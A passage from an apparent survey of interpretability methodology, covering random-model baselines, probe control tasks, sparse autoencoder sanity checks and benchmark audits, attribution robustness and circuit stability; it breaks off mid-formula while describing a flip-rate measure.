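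The size of an effect can't show whether a direction is the right one. The residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues defended also has a larger effect than its reference, a cut of 140.7% against 123.6%. In the toy network, the misleading direction has exactly the same effect as the whole state, so it would pass a test that rejects directions whose effect exceeds the reference. A researcher still needs other evidence, such as which components write to the direction and which read it.

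### Editing a fact where it is not stored

Model editing is a practical example of this problem. Engineers who want to change a fact in a model would naturally find where the model stores it and edit the weights there. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this approach on 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, completes correctly.

The experiment located each fact with causal tracing and edited it with ROME. Given "The Space Needle is in the city of", the model assigns "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. Causal tracing then restores the original activations of a few neighbouring MLP layers at a time and measures how much of the probability returns. Layers that restore more of it supposedly hold more of the information. ROME makes a small change to one MLP's $W_{out}$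 so that the model gives a new, false answer. Each edit's score was the rise in the new answer's probability as a share of the largest possible rise.

The average score was 99% at layer 6, ROME's default, and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. Many facts seemed to be stored well outside the layers that researchers usually edit, but editing those layers changed the facts anyway. At layer 6, facts with a stronger tracing effect were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13), and at most other layers there was almost no relationship. Layer choice alone explained 94.7% of the variation in scores, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. Scores were so close to the maximum at nearly every layer that tracing had little variation left to explain, but this also means that a successful edit is almost no evidence of where the fact is stored.

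Hase and colleagues then designed an editing task to match causal tracing as closely as possible, in which the edit has to restore the correct answer when noise is added to the subject. Tracing results did predict success on this task, but always editing an early-to-middle layer still worked better than using them to choose the layer.

The editing method ROME adds a matrix of the form $ab^\top$ to an MLP layer's output matrix $W_{out}$, so the layer writes an extra vector $a$ whenever the activation has a component along $b$. Makelov and colleagues show that this is nearly equivalent to intervening along a single direction of the MLP's activations, and the two matched closely in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL. When they removed the part of that direction that $W_{out}$ ignores, the edit scores fell below 0.001. ROME therefore appears to create a new route through the layer, which can work even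 if the fact wasn't stored there. That is fine for editing, whose purpose is to change the model, but a successful edit doesn't show that the model stored the fact in that layer.

The best layer to edit can also vary from fact to fact. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) measures, in Llama 3.1 8B, the mismatch between an English edit and the same fact in another language. For Hindi, the layer with the smallest mismatch ranged from 4 to 24 across 82 facts, and the most common layer was best for only 27 of them.

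## Comparison with random models and random features

Edits to GPT-J succeeded at almost any layer, and other interpretability scores can be just as poor at telling cases apart. A score supports an explanation only if the method would have scored worse where there was nothing to find. To check this, researchers randomise the model, the labels or part of the method, repeat the analysis and compare the scores. Removal tests apply the same logic when they compare highlighted words with random ones. Sutter and colleagues also applied it when they found that flexible maps could match an algorithm to untrained networks.

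### Heat maps of a randomised network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, applied the idea to heat maps for image classifiers. One of their tests randomises the network:

1. Draw a heat map for an image using the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the layer nearest the output with random numbers and draw the map again.
3. Do the same to the next layer down, and continue until no learned weights remain.
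4. At each step, measure how similar the new map is to the original, for example by the correlation between their rankings of the pixels.

The randomised network has lost what it learned, so a map that explained the original network's decision should change. A variant of the test randomised one layer at a time and left the others intact.

The other test randomises the training data. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels, so that a picture of a 7 might have the label 2, and trained a network until it fitted more than 95% of them. Such a network can only memorise its training images and does no better than guessing on new ones. They compared its heat maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. If a heat map of a CT scan stays the same when the network is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, the map cannot explain how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

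The maps from plain gradients changed in both tests, and so did those from GradCAM, which uses the gradient at the network's last convolutional layer. Guided BackProp, which computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network, gave nearly the same map however many layers were random. So did Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the GradCAM and Guided BackProp maps. The maps from these two guided methods closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses neither the network nor its training data. They can still look convincing, since most people would expect a bird classifier to look at a bird's outline.

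Two other methods, integrated gradients and gradient times input, gave mixed results. In the explanations for a photograph of a bird, the bird's outline remained visible after several blocks of layers were randomized. The pixel rankings also stayed similar when the signs of the scores were ignored, but with the signs included, the correlation fell to zero almost at once. Both methods multiply each pixel's value by some form of gradient. On a black background the pixel values are 0, so the product is 0 whatever the weights are, and the object's shape remains visible even when the gradients are meaningless.

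A method that fails these tests is unsuitable for any purpose that depends on what the network learned, such as debugging, but passing them shows only that the map depends on the weights. A method that used the weights to seed a random number generator, and coloured the pixels accordingly, would also pass. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the layer-by-layer test to a new image classifier, finds little similarity between the maps before and after the weights are randomised, and infers that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. The result shows that the maps are not just edge detection, but the test cannot show that they highlight what the model sees.

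### Probes trained on arbitrary labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn by itself rather than read from the model's activations. Their main example was a probe that predicts each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model that predates large transformers.

1. Give every word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random, drawing common tags more often.
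2. Label every occurrence of the word with that tag, whatever the context.
3. Train the same kind of probe on these arbitrary labels.
4. Subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real task. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

No language model could have learned the arbitrary tags, so a probe can get them right only by memorising a tag for each word.

| Probe | Real tags | Arbitrary tags | Selectivity |
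|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe was 0.1 points better than the linear one on real tags but could memorise nearly all the arbitrary ones, so its high accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Shrinking the hidden layer helped, but dropout, the most popular way of restraining probes, generally did not. On a harder task, predicting which other word each word depends on, one probe did better on the arbitrary labels (93.0%) than on the real ones (92.3%).

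Selectivity can also change a conclusion about the model. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Accuracy alone would suggest that the first layer represents parts of speech better. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes words easier to identify, which helps a probe to memorise.

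Accuracy on arbitrary labels therefore depends on the representation as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) confirmed this by repeating a control task on a language model with random weights, where accuracy dropped substantially for all three kinds of probe. A probe has to recognise a word before it can recall the word's tag, and some representations make words easier to recognise. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control is also a different kind of task from real tagging. A real tagger has to decide whether "run" is a noun or a verb in a given sentence, but under arbitrary labels "run" has the same tag everywhere, so the ideal solution is a lookup table that guesses the most frequent tag for unknown words.

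These objections make it hard to treat selectivity as an exact measure of what a model represents. The control is still useful, because a probe that predicts random labels as well as grammatical ones is weak evidence that the model represents grammar. In 2026, Barez and colleagues still presented control tasks as the baseline for probes.

### How automatic interpretability scores work

The problem is larger for sparse autoencoders, because a dictionary may contain tens of thousands of features, too many to check by hand. Researchers therefore automate the checking. One language model labels a feature, and a second model uses the label to predict where the feature is active in new texts. If it predicts well, the feature gets a high interpretability score.

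The second model's task varies. In simulation, the original version, it predicts how strongly the feature responds to each token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real values. Simulation is expensive. In detection, the model only decides which texts contain a token that activates the feature. In fuzzing, it judges whether the tokens marked in a text are the ones that activate the feature. EleutherAI, a research group that maintains an open-source version of the procedure, estimated that describing 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 to $8,500, depending on the model used, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

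A high score shows that the description predicts when the feature is active, but not that the model learned the feature during training or that later layers use it.

### Features of untrained transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised versions of the same models. In one version they replaced every weight matrix with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the original weights. In another they kept the trained vector for each token and randomised everything else, and in a third they used the weights from before training began. They also ran the trained model on random inputs, with a new random vector each time a token occurred, so that even two occurrences of "the" had unrelated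 vectors.

Each autoencoder had 100 features scored by fuzzing. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, and only the nonsense input brought them down to about chance. The gap in scores between trained and randomised models was wider for the smallest models. Measures of how well the autoencoders rebuilt the activations were also often similar for trained and randomised models.

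The features themselves were different, however. One feature of an untrained model responded to the word "trainers" whether the text was about a tennis club, medical simulators or Asics shoes. Heap and colleagues measured how far each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. If $p_t$ is the share of the activity that falls on token $t$, the spread is the entropy

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

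With logarithms to base 2, a feature that responds only to "trainers" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. In randomised models it tended to stay low. Some features of the trained model had both high entropy and a high interpretability score, which means they responded to many different words and a description still captured what the words had in common. The average interpretability score does not show this difference between trained and randomised models.

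Single-token features can survive in an untrained network because the network passes on structure that is already in the text. Suppose that an input $x$ is a sum of a few active features, $x = Dz$, where $z$ is mostly zeros. Multiplying by any weight matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z$$

The same sparse $z$ remains, with new directions, so a sparse autoencoder can find those directions even if $W$ is random. Heap and colleagues also found signs in small experiments that random networks with nonlinear layers make their inputs look sparser, but they did not determine which effect matters more in transformers.

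A randomised transformer has no learned computation, but it still has structure, which the autoencoder may describe correctly. A high score on a trained model is therefore not enough to show that the features come from training.

### A test with 3,200 known features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, avoided this ambiguity in one of their experiments by making up the features themselves. They drew 3,200 random directions $f_i$ in a space of 100 dimensions and generated artificial activations from them:

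$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{3200} b_i\, c_i\, f_i$$

Here $b_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is active and 0 otherwise, and $c_i$ is its strength. About 20 features were active at a time. Korznikov and colleagues gave the autoencoders the right dictionary size and the right number of active features, which nobody knows for a real model. They measured the share of the variance in the activations that each autoencoder reproduced. They also measured how closely the nearest direction in its dictionary matched each true direction, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

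They tested four designs, which differ mainly in how they keep most features at zero. TopK keeps a fixed number of the strongest features for every input, and BatchTopK keeps a fixed number on average across a batch. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature, and Matryoshka trains nested dictionaries of several sizes.

In the simpler setting, every feature was equally common. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the 3,200 true features. Only 3 of them had a match above 0.8 in BatchTopK's dictionary. TopK recovered 99.9% of them. Korznikov and colleagues think this is because TopK strictly limits the number of active features on every input, which leaves less room for alternative solutions.

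In the more realistic setting, the most common features appeared in about one input in 16 and the rarest in one in 300,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7% to 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were common ones, since common features account for most of the variance.

Good reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee that the features are right. It is less clear how far the failure rate carries over to language models. Korznikov and colleagues expect a more realistic test to be harder still, because the features of real networks are correlated. But their test is also harder than a real model in one way, because its features share a smaller space and are much easier to confuse. If features point in random directions, a typical feature's nearest neighbour has a similarity of about 0.34 when 3,200 features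 share 100 dimensions, but only about 0.09 when 73,728 share 2,304 dimensions, the sizes used in their experiments on a real model. The ratio of features to dimensions is the same in both cases. TopK's success shows that the simpler problem was solvable anyway.

### Autoencoders with frozen random parts

On real activations nobody knows the true features, so Korznikov and colleagues compared normal autoencoders with ones that had been partly prevented from learning. An autoencoder's encoder decides when each feature is active, and its decoder is the dictionary of directions. They built three baselines:

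- The frozen decoder keeps its random directions throughout training, and only the encoder learns.
- The soft-frozen decoder can adjust each direction, but must keep a similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
- The frozen encoder has random weights, so chance largely determines what activates each feature, and only the thresholds and the decoder learn.

They trained these on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and compared them with normal autoencoders on the usual tests. Sparse probing picks the single feature that best separates two classes, such as positive and negative reviews, and measures how well it classifies them. Causal editing takes a statement such as "Paris is in France", swaps some of the features of "Paris" for those of "Tokyo", and checks that the model now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there.

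Korznikov and colleagues' main result is that the baselines matched normal autoencoders, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. But their detailed results for BatchTopK show that the baseline scores don't all come from the same baseline.

| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
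| Normal | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Across two designs and three combinations of model and layer, normal autoencoders were significantly better than the baselines in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for sparse probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. The margins were often small, though, considering that the baselines were half random. With 73,728 features to choose from, a few will line up with any given concept by chance, which is probably why the baselines do well on sparse probing.

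The soft-frozen decoder, which came closest overall, is also the least random of the three. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that its directions have practically no chance of aligning fully with an arbitrary feature, but partial alignment is possible. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still reach a similarity of about 0.6 with any other direction, since $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$, while random directions in this space would rarely exceed 0.1. Training can therefore put a good deal of information into a soft-frozen decoder. Raising the minimum similarity to the starting point from 0.8 to 0.95, which lowers the 0.6 to about 0.3, reduced causal editing only from 0.73 to 0.68, so the tie doesn't depend entirely on partial alignment. The encoder was also free to learn. Even the frozen decoder contained some information about the model, because Korznikov and colleagues drew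 its random directions from a distribution fitted to the model's real activations.

On Llama 3 8B, the causal editing test hardly distinguished a normal autoencoder from a failed one with a frozen decoder. The frozen-decoder autoencoder explained none of the variance, and its features predicted concepts no better than chance, yet it scored 0.485 on causal editing, compared with 0.527 for the normal autoencoder. The score averages success at changing the target fact with success at leaving other facts alone, so an edit that does nothing probably scores about 0.5.

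### Are the benchmarks reliable?

These results could reflect bad features or bad tests. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six scores from SAEBench, the standard collection of tests for sparse autoencoders. The scores include causal editing, automatic interpretability, sparse probing, and a version of sparse probing with 113 datasets instead of 5.

The other two remove features and measure the effect on probes. Spurious correlation removal starts with a probe trained on biased data, such as data in which every doctor is a man, then removes the features most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. Targeted probe perturbation removes the features that matter most for recognising one profession and checks whether probes for other professions still work.

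Chanin made two damaged copies of an autoencoder trained on Gemma 2 2B. In one, he shuffled the decoder, so that each feature was active on the same texts as before but added another feature's direction to the reconstruction. In the other, he replaced the weights with random ones and tuned the threshold so that the usual number of features was active.

| Score | Original | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
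|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 5 features | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Sparse probing, 113 datasets | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automatic interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| Causal editing | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

The first three scores stayed the same when the decoder was shuffled, because they depend only on when features are active. An autoencoder whose features all have the wrong directions can therefore score as high for interpretability as the original. This also explains part of Korznikov and colleagues' result, since freezing the decoder can't directly lower a score that doesn't depend on it. The completely random autoencoder did worse on every score, but a reader who didn't know the baseline could mistake its 0.694 for interpretability for a mediocre real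 result.

The two scores based on removing features detected both kinds of damage, but they can still rank trained autoencoders badly, and Chanin recommends against using either. When he removed 500 features at a time, both scores fell as training went on, which would make an untrained autoencoder look better than a trained one. He also tested them on artificial activations with 16,384 known features. At its standard setting, targeted probe perturbation had almost no correlation with how well autoencoders recovered the true features (−0.03). Spurious correlation removal did better at its standard setting (0.65), but it still ranked a perfect autoencoder, built from the true features, below 11 of 35 trained ones. With 500 features removed, its correlation was −0.64, so better autoencoders tended to score worse.

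Sparse probing scores correlated better with the ground truth, at up to 0.87, but they reached their maximum long before the autoencoders were perfect. Chanin could not check interpretability or causal editing in this way, because both require real language.

Scores also vary randomly between runs. Chanin ran each test five times on the same autoencoder and calculated how large a difference between two single runs must be to be meaningful. For sparse probing with one feature, the threshold was 0.035, larger than the 0.03 difference between the frozen decoder and the normal autoencoder in Korznikov and colleagues' experiment, although they averaged over three runs. For the version with 113 datasets, the threshold was only 0.004, which is one reason Chanin considers this version the most reliable of the six tests. When he compared four similar autoencoders, each trained from three random seeds,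 on several scores a different autoencoder came first for each seed.

### What a tie with a random baseline proves

A tie with the random baseline means that the score, by itself, is not evidence for the claim, but it doesn't show why the scores are the same. The score may be too weak to detect a real difference, the features may be no better than random ones, or the random version may contain the same structure because that structure comes from the text.

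Further controls can separate these cases. Chanin knew that the shuffled decoder was damaged, yet the interpretability score didn't change, which clearly shows a weak score. Artificial data can show that features are wrong, because the right ones are known. Heap and colleagues' nonsense input removed the consistent link between words and vectors, and the scores collapsed, which suggests that they depended on structure in the text. Their entropy measure showed that trained models had a kind of feature that random ones lacked, so the interpretability score had missed a real difference. Much of what it did measure probably came from the text.

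Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, points out that comparing decoder directions with the true ones doesn't test whether the encoder activates each feature at the right times. Korznikov and colleagues' recovery measure has this limitation, so even a good result on it would leave the encoder's activations untested.

Similarity scores also need a random baseline. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* compares the similarity of dictionaries trained from different random seeds with that of random dictionaries. With limited compute, the autoencoders' similarity stayed within 1.5% of the random level, even though their reconstruction appeared to have stopped improving.

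### Replies from defenders of sparse autoencoders

Much of the defence accepts the experimental results but disputes what they imply. In *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, an online discussion prompted partly by Heap and colleagues' paper, one commenter attributes the result to single-token features. These are the easiest to describe, because a language model can apply the hypothesis "active on this word" almost perfectly, and random networks have plenty of them. Another commenter blames the evaluation methods and would bet that features from random networks are much worse than those from trained ones. Heap and colleagues' entropy measurements support both points. Heap and colleagues also say that their results don't show that sparse autoencoders fail to learn anything from trained models.

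Commenters also note that the control wasn't new. In 2023 Anthropic's researchers trained an autoencoder on a one-layer model with random weights. They found many single-token features, such as one for "span", and others that responded to arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts like computer code, which they could not sensibly interpret. They concluded that training gives a model's activations a richer structure than the text alone provides. But they based that conclusion on inspecting the features by hand, which automatic scores were meant to replace.

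The single-token reply works less well against Korznikov and colleagues, who used activations from a trained model and randomised the autoencoder instead. Some of their soft-frozen features had descriptions that go beyond single words, such as "time-related expressions indicating future events and deadlines". The better reply is that their baselines kept a trained half and that normal autoencoders still won most comparisons. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a criticism of how people evaluate sparse autoencoders, not a verdict on the approach. They recommend that anyone proposing a new design train the three baselines alongside it and report the gap on each test separately.

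Peng, Movva and colleagues, in *Position*, defend a narrower use of sparse autoencoders. They argue that these may be poor tools for acting on known concepts, where most of the negative results lie, but are especially good at discovering concepts nobody thought to look for. Many false features are acceptable if researchers use a dictionary to generate ideas and check each promising one separately, but not if they claim that the dictionary lists the units a model computes with. Researchers could also use frozen baselines to test the claim about discovery, by comparing how many of the concepts suggested by a normal dictionary and by a half-random one survive those checks.

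## Robustness to inputs, data samples and the analyst's choices

A robustness test changes something that should not matter and checks that the explanation stays the same, whereas a random baseline changes something that should matter, such as the model's weights, and checks that the explanation changes too. Experimenters vary four kinds of things in robustness tests, and a change in the explanation is sometimes justified.

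| What varies | Example | When the explanation should change |
|---|---|---|
| The input, slightly | A photograph with faint noise added | If the model's reasoning differs between the two inputs |
| The sample of prompts | Another hundred sentences like the one about Mary and John | Never, apart from statistical noise |
| The wording or variant of a task | Three names in the sentence instead of two | If the model handles the variants differently |
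| The analyst's settings | Mean ablation instead of another prompt's activations | If the settings amount to different questions |

### Small changes to the input

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, proposed a way to measure how much an input attribution changes between neighbouring inputs. Let $e(x)$ be the list of scores that a method gives for input $x$. The researcher searches all inputs $x'$ within a small distance $\epsilon$ of $x$ for the one whose scores differ most, relative to how far away it is:

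$$\hat{L}(x) = \max_{\|x - x'\| \le \epsilon} \frac{\|e(x) - e(x')\|}{\|x - x'\|}$$

If moving the input by 0.01 moves the scores by 0.5, the ratio is 50. Such ratios estimate the local Lipschitz constant. No particular value counts as good, so Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used it only to compare methods. For categorical data, where small steps make little sense, they compared nearby real examples from the test set.

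An image classifier gave a photograph of a dog a probability of 0.7308 of being a bull mastiff and an almost indistinguishable copy 0.7307, yet the gradient heat maps for the two were remarkably different. On handwritten digits, minor changes to the image significantly affected every method, LIME most of all. Methods that query the model on altered inputs, such as LIME and SHAP (which estimates Shapley values), were generally less stable than methods based on gradients. The real gap may be wider, because LIME and SHAP are slow and the search for similar inputs with different explanations tried only 40 neighbours per input for them, against 200 for the other methods. However, LIME works from randomly altered copies of the input, so some of its instability probably has nothing to do with the change in the input.

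### When an explanation ought to change

A method that gives the same scores to every input explains nothing, but it does perfectly on this measure because its ratio is 0 everywhere.

Faithful methods can also score badly. Suppose a model outputs the larger of two numbers. For the input (1.01, 1), the gradient gives the scores 1 and 0. For (1, 1.01), it gives 0 and 1. The output is 1.01 in both cases and the inputs are about 0.014 apart, but the scores are 1.41 apart, a ratio of 100. If the numbers differ by 0.001 instead of 0.01, the ratio is 1,000. Both explanations are right, since a slight increase in the larger number changes the output and a slight increase in the smaller one does not. A faithful method would score even worse on an erratic model that switched its reasoning at thousands of such points. The test therefore relies on Jacovi and Goldberg's prediction assumption, that similar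 inputs with similar outputs involve similar reasoning.

Smoothing makes explanations more stable but can make them less accurate at each point. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the input. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves a limit on how fast the explanations from SmoothGrad, and from a variant of LIME, can change as the input changes. The limit is proportional to the model's largest gradient and inversely proportional to the amount of noise. In the example with two numbers, adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 changes the scores to about 0.53 and 0.47 at the first point and 0.47 and 0.53 at the second, and the ratio falls from 100 to under 6. The smoothed scores are a fair summary of the neighbourhood but are inaccurate at both points.

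Some remedies change the model instead of the explanation. According to *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, theoretical work has traced the instability of gradient explanations to a lack of smoothness in the model, and training with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, is one way to reduce the instability. An unstable explanation may therefore accurately reflect an erratic model.

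Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola discuss an image classifier that relies on the object in the picture and, for some images, on background noise. They think an engineer debugging the classifier probably wants the explanation to include the noisy pixels. Someone who wants to learn about the objects needs the features that the model uses consistently, so the explanation may have to be more robust than the model. But leaving out pixels that influenced a prediction makes the explanation less faithful to that prediction.

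### The same network with shifted inputs

A sharper test changes how the input is encoded and adjusts the network so that it computes the same thing. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, added a constant $m$ to every input and corrected the bias $b$ of each neuron in the first layer:

$$w^\top (x + m) + (b - w^\top m) = w^\top x + b$$

Kindermans and colleagues used a classifier of handwritten digits with 98.3% accuracy. In its original encoding, pixels ran from 0 for black to 1 for white. They subtracted 1 from every pixel value, so that black became −1 and white became 0. The networks for the two encodings have the same weights and gradients, and give the same output for every image.

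Plain gradients and Guided BackProp gave identical heat maps for the two networks, but gradient times input did not. For example, a grey pixel with a gradient of 2 scores 1 in the first encoding, where its value is 0.5, and −1 in the second, where its value is −0.5. Integrated gradients multiplies an average gradient by the difference between the input and a baseline that the analyst chooses. Its maps differed between the networks when the baseline was all zeros, but matched when the baseline was the darkest pixel value, because the shift moved that baseline too. Even with the darkest-pixel baseline, the maps differed when the shift varied from pixel to pixel.

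Kindermans and colleagues count any change in the map as a failure, but both maps could be accurate. Zero means black in one encoding and white in the other, so one map compares the digit with a black image and the other compares it with a white one. Similarly, an applicant refused credit can get different reasons depending on the profile they are compared with. Analysts who use zero as the default may not know which comparison they have made.

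Passing the test is weak evidence. Guided BackProp passes it, even though it failed Adebayo and colleagues' randomisation test. People can also deliberately manipulate a model or its explanations, and stability under accidental changes does not protect against that.

### Circuits as statistical estimates

An input attribution concerns one input, whereas a circuit is supposed to hold for a whole task, and the researcher has only a sample of prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat circuit discovery as a problem of estimating a quantity from that sample. Let $S(e, x, x')$ be the change in the output when edge $e$ carries its value from a contrasting prompt $x'$ during a run on $x$. The importance of the edge is the average over all the prompts that make up the task:

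$$\mu_e = \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,x')}\big[S(e, x, x')\big]$$

Researchers estimate $\mu_e$ from a finite set of prompts, rank the edges, and keep the top ones. Méloux and colleagues patched every edge in GPT-2 small exactly to measure how much $S$ varies between prompts. The standard deviation was often close to half the mean, and it often exceeded the mean when they used the gradient-based approximation EAP instead.

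Averaging over prompts removes much of that variation. If the standard deviation equals the mean, the average over 100 prompts has a standard error of about 10% of the mean. This error matters when the researcher has to decide which edges to include in the circuit. Suppose two edges have true effects of 1.00 and 0.95 and only one can be included. If their errors are independent, about 36% of samples of 100 prompts would rank them in the wrong order. A model with tens of thousands of edges can have many near the cut-off, in which case part of the circuit depends on which prompts happened to be sampled.

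To see how much the circuits change, Méloux and colleagues used the bootstrap, a standard statistical technique. They made 100 new datasets by drawing prompts at random from the original one, with repeats allowed, and ran the whole search on each. They compared the resulting circuits two at a time. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of edges in two circuits, the Jaccard index is the number of edges in both sets divided by the number in at least one:

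$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

It is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits with no edge in common. The averages below cover GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. The tasks are the indirect object task, subject–verb agreement, and completing a sentence with a later year than the one it mentions. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's.

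| Source of the new data | Average Jaccard index | Circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resampling | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| New datasets of the same kind | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 0.15 |

Two circuits of the same size with an index of 0.56 share about 72% of their edges. Resampling the original prompts changes circuits more than rewording them does. This may be because a bootstrap dataset leaves out about 37% of the original prompts on average and repeats others, so it contains less information than a fresh dataset of the same size. The rows are also not strictly comparable, since the agreement task had no paraphrases.

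Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that researchers call a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. But the index treats all edges as equally important, so a circuit could fail because its minor edges vary, even if its main edges stay the same. They also stress that unstable estimates don't prove that several explanations fit equally well. The instability may come from sampling noise, which more prompts would reduce, but more prompts would not help if the explanation is not identifiable.

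The choice of search method mattered even more than the sample. Seven versions of the EAP family were run on the instruction-tuned Llama model with the same data, and each circuit was compared with the most typical of the seven. For the indirect object task, one version found nine edges, only one of which was among the six in the typical circuit. For the task about years, one version found ten edges, three of which were among the 28 in the typical circuit. But the indirect object circuits gave a different answer from the model on 69% to 82% of prompts. Circuits that explain so little could easily differ for that reason, so this comparison can't show how much good circuits would vary.

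### Transfer between variants of a task

Even a large, representative sample may contain prompts that the model handles in different ways. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, first showed that a circuit's faithfulness score can hide this. They mixed equal numbers of addition problems and entity-binding prompts, which list the contents of several boxes (a key in one, a rose in another) and ask what one of them holds. They then looked for a single circuit in Llama 3.1 8B.

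The mixed circuit, found on data from both tasks, scored 0.92 on addition, where 1 matches the full model. A circuit found on addition alone scored the same. On entity binding, the mixed circuit scored 0.70 and the specialised circuit scored 0.60. The specialised circuits scored only −0.17 and 0.12 on each other's task, so the model does the two tasks differently. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 15% appeared only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, 28% in both and 2% in neither. A researcher who didn't know that the data contained two tasks could take the mixed circuit's high scores as evidence of one mechanism.

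Rai and colleagues then looked for the same problem within single tasks. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the complexity (two or three people in the sentence), the syntax (active or passive) or the subject matter (names or single letters). They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on other variants of the same task. They counted a circuit as failing to transfer if its score on another variant was lower than the score of that variant's own circuit by more than sampling noise could explain.

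| Task | Transfer both ways | Transfer one way | No transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All pairs, three models | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Only 43 of the 136 pairs transferred both ways. One of the largest losses was in Qwen2.5-7B, where the circuit for retrieving the first object in a list scored 0.93 on its own variant and 0.27 when the question was about the eighth. However, entity binding accounts for 101 of the pairs, so the overall proportion mostly describes that task. One-way transfer also need not mean that two variants use separate mechanisms, because the circuit for a harder variant may contain everything the easier one needs.

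The seven pairs with no transfer are the best evidence that a model handles two variants differently. Their circuits also shared the fewest edges, with a median Jaccard index of 0.45, but the median for pairs that transferred both ways was only 0.54. Edge overlap alone would therefore be a poor guide to which circuits are interchangeable.

As a remedy, Rai and colleagues suggest clustering the prompts before the search, according to which edges matter for each one. The clusters separated the two variants in all seven of those pairs. Where circuits transferred in at least one direction, the clusters were not consistently more informative than random groups, so the method seems to find only clear differences.

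### Two analysts and one model

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured how often two competent analysts would reach conflicting conclusions if they studied the same prompts in the same model but made different choices. The motivation was the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to file documents that describe, among other things, "the general logic of the AI system". A circuit could supply part of that description, but Mahale argues that it would be worth filing only if a second analyst would file something compatible.

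Mahale used GPT-2 small and the indirect object task, and fixed the analysis plan before running the main experiment. The grid crossed seven choices, and every option came from published software:

- seven ways to score edges during the search
- seven kinds of ablation
- four kinds of contrasting prompts, for the ablations that use them
- four measures for judging the circuit
- three thresholds for deciding its size
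- two versions of the prompts
- five random samples of prompts

One of the seven scoring methods crashed, which left 15,840 combinations. In 8,279 of them no circuit met the threshold, so 7,561 remained. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a statement of where most of it lay (early, middle or late layers) and how large it was (sparse, moderate or distributed).

The main result is the flip rate, which is the probability that two combinations picked at random give different statements. If $n_c$ of the $N$ combinations give statement $c$, it is

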